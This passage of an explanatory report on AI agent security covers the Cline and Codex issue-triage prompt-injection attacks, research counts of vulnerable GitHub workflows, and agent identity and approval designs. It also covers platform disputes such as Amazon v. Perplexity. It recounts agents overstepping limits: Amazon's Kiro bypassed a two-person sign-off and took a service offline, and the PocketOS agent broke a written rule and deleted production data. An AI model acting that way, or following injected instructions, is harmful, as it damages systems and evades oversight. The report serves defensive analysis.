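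Another old problem was that tokens meant for test releases could also publish production versions, much as PocketOS's domain token could delete disks. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) likewise finds that the attack combined familiar techniques in a new way.

The agent gave attackers an easier way in. Previously, an attacker had to get code into one of the project's jobs, for instance by taking over a maintainer's account or finding a job that ran code from strangers. At Cline, a sentence in a form open to everyone was enough. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text doesn't have to be a valid command, unlike in the older attack on badly written scripts. Passing the issue title along as data therefore wouldn't have made it safe.

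A maintainer who read the same title might have wondered why sorting a bug report required installing anything. Even if fooled, they would probably have installed the program on their own computer, which would have been bad for them but wouldn't have put altered libraries in the project's cache.

Cline could have stopped the attack at several points without solving prompt injection. Khan recommended that the sorting agent have no tools for running commands or changing files, that publishing jobs stop using the cache, and that nightly versions have their own package and tokens. Publishing without the cache would add a few minutes to each release.

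### What Cline, GitHub and Anthropic changed

Cline removed the sorting agent and stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs. The advisory also reports that Cline now uses trusted publishing for its npm releases. Under this system, npm accepts a release from a particular GitHub job, which proves its identity with a short-lived credential, so there is no stored token to steal.

This was a smaller change than it sounds, because StepSecurity found that earlier versions of Cline had already come through trusted publishing, while someone had published 2.3.0 by hand from a user account. The old token was still valid and let the attacker bypass trusted publishing, so deleting the token was the more important repair. Trusted publishing also offers little protection if an attacker gets code into the publishing job, and it has had flaws of its own, including one that *npm Trusted Publishing flaw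 left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reported in October.

On June 26, 2026, GitHub stopped jobs that outsiders can trigger from saving to the main branch's cache, though they can still load files from it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Under this rule, a job like Cline's could not have replaced the libraries. A few projects lose some caching as a result, but their jobs log a warning and continue.

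The rule depends only on what starts a job. Outsiders can't start scheduled jobs, so those jobs keep full access to the cache. An agent that sorts new issues once an hour would read the same text from strangers and could still write to the cache. Wang and colleagues found that Google's official example of a scheduled sorting job for its Gemini agent was vulnerable to hostile issues, and Google has since fixed it.

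Another GitHub change that month made it harder for jobs to accidentally run code from strangers' pull requests. GitHub (2026) notes that the change doesn't cover other triggers, such as comments on issues. Organizations can now also set policies on who may trigger jobs, but a project that wants an agent to answer the public still has to let the public trigger it.

Anthropic's component used to post a public summary of each run by default, and an attacker could have told the agent to include secrets in it. Anthropic has turned these summaries off by default, according to Tenki, which sells an AI code reviewer. The tokens at Cline leaked a different way, through the nightly job.

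### Similar set-ups in late 2026

The best count of exploitable jobs dates from May 2026, before GitHub changed the cache. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 automated jobs that used AI components and confirmed that 496, in 440 projects, were exploitable. In 86.5% of the 496, the hostile text could arrive through an issue's title or body. The researchers confirmed the cases by reviewing the job files, without attacking the projects.

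Most of the 496 were less dangerous than Cline's. In 103 of them, about 0.8% of all the jobs examined, a stranger's text went straight to an agent with tools. In most of the others, a model without tools produced text, such as a summary, that an ordinary script then used unsafely.

Only 21 of the 1,033 components that the researchers analyzed had a setting that limits who may trigger them. Warning maintainers was slow. Of the 187 previously unknown cases that the researchers prioritized, 102 were in projects with no private way to report a flaw. The researchers had received 26 responses by the time they wrote the paper.

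The problem affects agents from more than one company. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven kinds of attack on real GitHub jobs that used agents from four AI providers. Two of the attacks, which used a project's configuration files, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

A case very similar to Cline's came to light at OpenAI in November. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, examined the agent that labeled issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Any GitHub user could trigger the labeling agent, and its instructions included the issue's title and body. The researchers say they found a way to use this agent to take control of the official Codex package on npm, which developers download millions of times a month.

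Antipov (2026) points out in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that the researchers demonstrated only part of the attack. They ran commands and extracted tokens in their own test environment, where the agent had looser restrictions than in OpenAI's published settings. They did not publish an altered version of Codex, and GitHub's June change may have blocked the step that used the cache. The case is good evidence that a leading AI company was still letting strangers' text reach an agent near its publishing system, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have completed the whole attack.

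Hidden text addressed to AI systems is easy to find on GitHub, but most of it isn't an attack. A November study, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026), found that projects mainly use it to direct their own agents. A scanner that flagged all such text would raise many false alarms. It could also miss a case like Cline's, where the instruction was visible in the issue title.

Developers who still want an agent to sort issues can limit what it can do. Wang and colleagues suggest giving it only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps strangers' words out of the instructions, but the model still reads them, so it probably reduces the risk without removing it. A maintainer who approved each issue first would have seen the visible title at Cline, but not the invisible instructions in the test that Eykholt and colleagues described. Approving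 issues would also bring back some of the work the agent was meant to save.

OpenAI went further and replaced its labeling agent with a call to a model that can't run commands. Such a model can't investigate a bug, but choosing a label rarely requires that. The script that applies the label should still accept only labels from a fixed list, because a hostile issue can influence this model's answer too. With that check, a hostile title could at most get the wrong label put on an issue.

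## How platforms could be redesigned, and who disagrees

OpenAI removed the tools from one issue-labeling agent, and Railway delayed one command. Each repair fixed its own problem but didn't help users of other services. Broader proposals would change how all platforms identify agents, what they let agents do, and whether they may turn agents away. The last question is the most disputed, and Amazon and Perplexity argued over it before a US appeals court in 2026.

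### A separate identity for the agent

Many of the agents in the earlier cases acted with a person's login or access token. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, from Amazon in 2025. An agent called Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours.

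The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and a credential that covers one task for a limited time. Suppose Ana asks an agent to add up November's invoices, which she keeps with an online accounting service. The request could run as follows:

1. The harness asks the service's login server for permission to read invoices on Ana's behalf, and identifies the agent.
2. Ana logs in, sees the agent's name and the requested scope, and approves the request for one hour.
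3. The login server issues a token that names Ana as the account holder and the agent as the party acting for her.
4. The harness sends the token with each request, and the service checks that it is genuine, still valid and broad enough for the action.
5. The service returns the invoices and records both names in its log.

If an invoice contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the service refuses, because the token covers only reading. The log also becomes more useful:

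| Log entry | Agent using Ana's login | Agent with its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ana | Ana |
| Acting party | Not recorded | Invoice agent, session 83 |
| Permission used | Everything Ana can do | Read invoices, until 11:00 |
| Action | Opened invoice 2041 | Opened invoice 2041 |

An investigator could now tell Ana's actions from the agent's, which South found is often impossible with service logs. The service could also suspend the agent without locking Ana out, or give it a separate rate limit. But the log can't show why the agent opened invoice 2041. The entry would look the same whether Ana wanted it opened or a stranger's text sent the agent there.

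The main objection is that somebody has to choose the scope before the work starts. This is easy for a task like adding up invoices, but an agent sorting out a billing problem may discover halfway through that it needs to change a record. Either it has to stop and ask for that access, or it has to start with broader access that it may not need. The service also has to divide its permissions finely enough, and Railway's narrowest token could still delete disks.

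Most of the technical parts already exist. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) consider verified delegation feasible as an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. Token exchange, a 2020 OAuth extension, already has a field for the party acting on the account holder's behalf. Model Context Protocol servers can issue short-lived tokens through OAuth, as Railway's does, though Ganesan's figures suggest that few do.

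An agent browsing an ordinary website presents no such token, so the site needs another way to identify it. The agent's operator could sign each request with a secret key, and the website could check the signature against a published key. Pattison and colleagues note that Cloudflare, which shields many websites from unwanted traffic, has proposed its own way of recognizing properly identified agents.

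Agreement on standards is further off than the technology. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on. In 2026 NIST called for evidence on agent security, a step that comes before writing a standard.

Reid and colleagues also explain why progress will probably be uneven. A company that runs every agent in a system can impose its own rules. Companies sharing a marketplace have to agree on rules, and on the open internet no central authority can require anyone to follow them. For example, Amazon could give Kiro an identity, but it can't require Perplexity's agent to carry one.

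### An interface built for agents

In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang and colleagues propose redesigning the software itself. Services would offer small, self-contained actions that an agent can call without relying on hidden screen state. Each action would have an explicit contract listing its inputs, outputs, side effects and possible failures. They also want actions to be safe to retry wherever possible, which idempotency keys can provide.

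Previews and undo would fit this design. Deleting the folder from Section 1 could take two calls. The first would change nothing and return a preview number with a description of what the deletion would do: 412 files would be deleted, 36 of them edited this week, and Ana could recover them for thirty days. The second would have to include that number, and the service would reject the call if the folder had changed since the preview. After the deletion, the service would return a code for undoing it.

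The PocketOS incident is the best case for previews. The agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A preview naming the production database would have given it the missing fact before the deletion ran. But the agent also broke a written rule, so it might still have gone ahead, and a preview therefore doesn't replace soft delete.

Some actions can't really be undone. A service can restore a folder, but it can't retrieve an email that someone has read. It could hold outgoing messages for a few minutes so that Ana can cancel them, but this would slow conversations down. A data leak is even harder to reverse, because the attacker has a copy as soon as the request arrives.

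Companies would also have to build and maintain a second interface. Wang and colleagues accept that many systems will need to serve both people and agents, and that standards for agent interfaces are immature. They leave open how much each action should do. If an action does too much, agents can't adapt it to their task, and if it does too little, they have to plan long sequences of calls. Without a trial, it's unclear how many failures such interfaces would prevent.

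A larger difficulty is that agents can still use the old interface. The agent in Zenity's attack used 1Password's ordinary website, so even a carefully designed agent interface alongside it would have made no difference. A new interface can protect people only if agents have a reason to use it or the service can keep them off the screens it made for people.

### When to ask a person

Requiring a person's approval is the easiest of these proposals to add to existing software. That person can catch a mistake that no rule anticipated, but only if they read the request.

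The incident study that includes the Kiro case gives reasons to doubt how well this works. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 documented incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in every step and when the agent took the lead. Closer involvement changed the form of a failure, such as whether the person could still stop it, but didn't eliminate any kind. The researchers conclude that approval checkpoints would have missed some of the failures.

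They also cite earlier research on automated recommendations, which found that people assigned to review them came to accept them without the scrutiny they were supposed to provide. The better the system performed, the less prepared these reviewers were to take over from it.

The incident collection can't show how often people approve requests without reading them, because reports rarely record an agent's approval requirements consistently and approvals that led to no harm never enter the databases. But the number of requests alone may be a problem. At the rates measured for two browser defenses in Section 4, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would get about 37 requests a day from SPIDES and about 4 from SOPGuard. If one request in a thousand were malicious, the SPIDES user would see one roughly every 27 days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones.

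It therefore makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or that reach someone else. These include payments, messages to outsiders, public posts, permanent deletion, changes to passwords or recovery addresses, and grants of lasting access to another program. An agent can read, draft, sort and move files to the trash without approval, as long as the platform logs these actions.

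The request should also come from the service and show facts the service has checked, such as the amount and recipient. The agent's own summary is a poor guide, as Hossen's experiment showed. The person should answer on a device the agent can't operate, as with 1Password's fingerprint check.

This doesn't prevent harm that builds up from small steps. Opening an email and posting a link each look harmless, but together they can send a password to an attacker through a link preview. Asking the user about every link would again produce too many requests.

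Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between handing everything to an agent and doing everything by hand. Ana could approve up to €200 of spending at one named shop until the evening, instead of approving each item. She would then make only one decision, which she has a reason to think about, and the shop can enforce the limit if it is part of the agent's credential.

### Platforms that refuse agents

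A platform can also avoid these problems by keeping agents out. Pattison and colleagues report that in February 2026 Nikita Bier, who leads product at X, threatened to ban users who even experimented with OpenClaw-style automated access.

Wikipedia is a better example of why a platform might want this power. In March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, began editing articles and writing new ones. Volunteers soon flagged it, the agent identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues, who generally favor access for agents, accept the ban. They point out that one such agent is not a serious problem, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes.

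Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about a different kind of agent, one that shops for a customer who already has an account. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told its chief executive that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. In October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written on Amazon's behalf, said Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon compared Comet's agent to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

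Amazon's lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of the store while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the injunction, then canceled it on August 4.

The decision depended on which computer contacts Amazon. Smith (2026), who wrote the court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explains that Comet runs on the customer's own machine, where the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the store but never communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith concluded that the customer accesses Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity probably hasn't "accessed" Amazon's computers in the legal sense. Smith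 adds that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this conclusion legally and technically right. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarizes another brief, written with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

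The ruling concerns only a preliminary order and the facts then before the court, so it does not establish a general right to use agents. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers might fare worse in court, because those servers would contact Amazon directly. Smith notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

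Amazon has since moved in that direction. It asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

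Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violates the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". If the customer is the one who accesses the store, as the court reasoned, the customer may also be the one who breaks its rules, and Amazon could respond by closing the customer's account.

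### The platform's reasons and the user's claim

Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalized parts of Amazon's shopping pages. The company argues that an app that buys from other businesses should respect their decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. Meta says Muse never sees passwords or payment methods.

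Zenity's attack shows that a hijacked Comet agent could do real damage inside a customer's account, but Amazon offered the court little evidence of this risk in its own store. Only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Amazon also has commercial reasons to want people on its pages. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that advertising worth tens of billions of dollars may be the main issue, and notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant.

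In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether a customer may use an agent for something the customer could do by hand. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the account's existing privileges. The holder can revoke the right, and the agent acts as the holder's representative and can do nothing the holder couldn't. The right doesn't permit scraping data, evading security checks or ignoring rate limits.

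Their economic model has three parties: the user, the agent's developer and the platform. Each invests before they agree on how to divide the benefits. The user sets up ways of working with the agent, the developer adapts it to the platform, and the platform builds fraud checks and security. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution to the total across every order in which the three could join.

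A small example with invented numbers shows why control matters. Suppose automated shopping is worth €60 when all three cooperate.

| Who controls access | Value if the platform doesn't cooperate | User and developer together receive | Platform receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform, which can block the agent | €0 | €40 | €20 |
| The user, whose agent can still work through the ordinary website | €30 | €50 | €10 |

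If the user and developer have to spend €45 in advance, they lose €5 when the platform controls access and gain €5 when the user does. They therefore don't build the service if they expect the platform to control access, even though it would be worth more than it cost them. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Giving users full control causes another problem. Some of the harm a careless agent does falls on the platform, other customers or people whose data the agent reads, rather than on the agent's developer, so the developer spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for authorization, revocation, record-keeping, rate limits and security, but it could refuse any agent that failed them.

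Zhang and Xu describe their simulations as illustrations, not estimates of any real dispute. They find that user control works best for services where the agent adds most of the value, and platform control for those where the main danger is to other people's privacy, as in a social network. By that reasoning, X has a better case for keeping agents out than Amazon does.

Certification would be hard to run. Developers replace their models every few months, so a certificate for one version may mean little for the next. A test can confirm that an agent keeps records and obeys rate limits, but no test so far can establish that it will always resist prompt injection. Small developers may also find certification too expensive, which would favor companies like Meta.

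Pattison and colleagues defend the user's claim more strongly, arguing that an agent resembles a browser and that a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser a customer prefers. Under their proposal, a platform could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the mildest means that works. Valid reasons would include server load, fraud and third parties' privacy, but not protecting a competitive position. They doubt that lost advertising should count either, since the law lets people use ad blockers.

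The comparison with a browser is limited because an agent, unlike a browser, can choose what to buy and can follow instructions contained in a product review. Agents can also put more load on a website than their users would. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times the traffic of a person. Companies collecting training data could also pose as users' agents. By one Cloudflare estimate, training-data scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. Pattison and colleagues respond that agents should have to identify themselves so that platforms can distinguish them from scrapers.

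### Agents that don't identify themselves

The Amazon case also centered on identification. Browsers send websites a short label, the user-agent string, which normally gives the browser's name and version. Perplexity chose not to use a label showing that a customer had switched on its agent. Amazon could have used such a label to block the agent.

Nothing on the web ensures that this label is true, because a program can send any text its developer chooses. Websites have therefore looked for other signs of automation, such as very fast requests, suspicious internet addresses and technical traces of a browser running without a screen. These signs worked fairly well against simple scrapers, but an agent in Ana's own browser has her internet address, cookies and login. Pattison and colleagues report that agents can also avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that revealed earlier programs.

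Even if a website finds a reliable sign, it may not work for long. Amazon's complaint, as summarized in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after the block.

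If agents signed their requests, a website could verify which company's agent sent each one, but an unsigned request could still come from a person or an agent. The website would have to treat all unsigned visitors as people or make them prove it. Stricter proof would annoy people and could shut out those who rely on assistive software.

Disclosure also puts honest developers at a disadvantage if platforms block every agent that identifies itself, because dishonest developers keep their access. Pattison and colleagues therefore want to require agents to identify themselves and platforms to publish what they block and why. Certified delegation similarly gives access to agents that submit to the standards. Some developers would still hide their agents, but they would gain less by doing so.

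Identification also reduces privacy. Anyone can read a public web page without giving a name, but users would lose that anonymity if their agents always named them. Pattison and colleagues suggest that on such pages the agent should declare only that someone has authorized it.

### New rules or familiar precautions

Stack Overflow comes closest to holding that familiar security practice is enough, since it views the Instagram thefts as an ordinary engineering gap. Abdelwahab takes a similar view of the PocketOS deletion, which Railway addressed by adding a delay rather than redesigning its API. The appeals court was similarly cautious about the law. Smith wrote that the opinion does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expects legal understanding to change with the technology.

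Pattison and colleagues take the opposite view of the law, arguing that courts are applying rules for scrapers to something quite different, and that platforms and AI companies will settle the question privately unless the public debates it first. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about software design and call for developers to change what they build.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. A service can adopt narrower tokens, delayed deletion and checks on account ownership without a new law or an agreement between companies, so it has little reason to wait. But these precautions don't determine whether Amazon may refuse a customer's agent. Even if the store and the agent were both perfectly secure, Amazon could still turn Comet away unless a law let Comet operate without Amazon's permission.

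Pattison and colleagues admit that the second route is difficult in the United States. The Supreme Court has held that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors, and recent court decisions have limited the Federal Trade Commission's power to write broad rules. They see more hope in requiring disclosure. The commission can already act against deceptive practices, which might include selling a subscription while secretly blocking the customer's agent. They also point to Senator Mark Warner's draft bill on access for AI agents, released for discussion on June 29, 2026.

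A disclosure rule would be a modest start, and it would suit both camps better than a general right of access. Platforms could still refuse agents, but they would have to tell customers, who could then switch to a competitor. Switching is a much more realistic option for someone choosing between two online shops than for someone whose friends are all on X.
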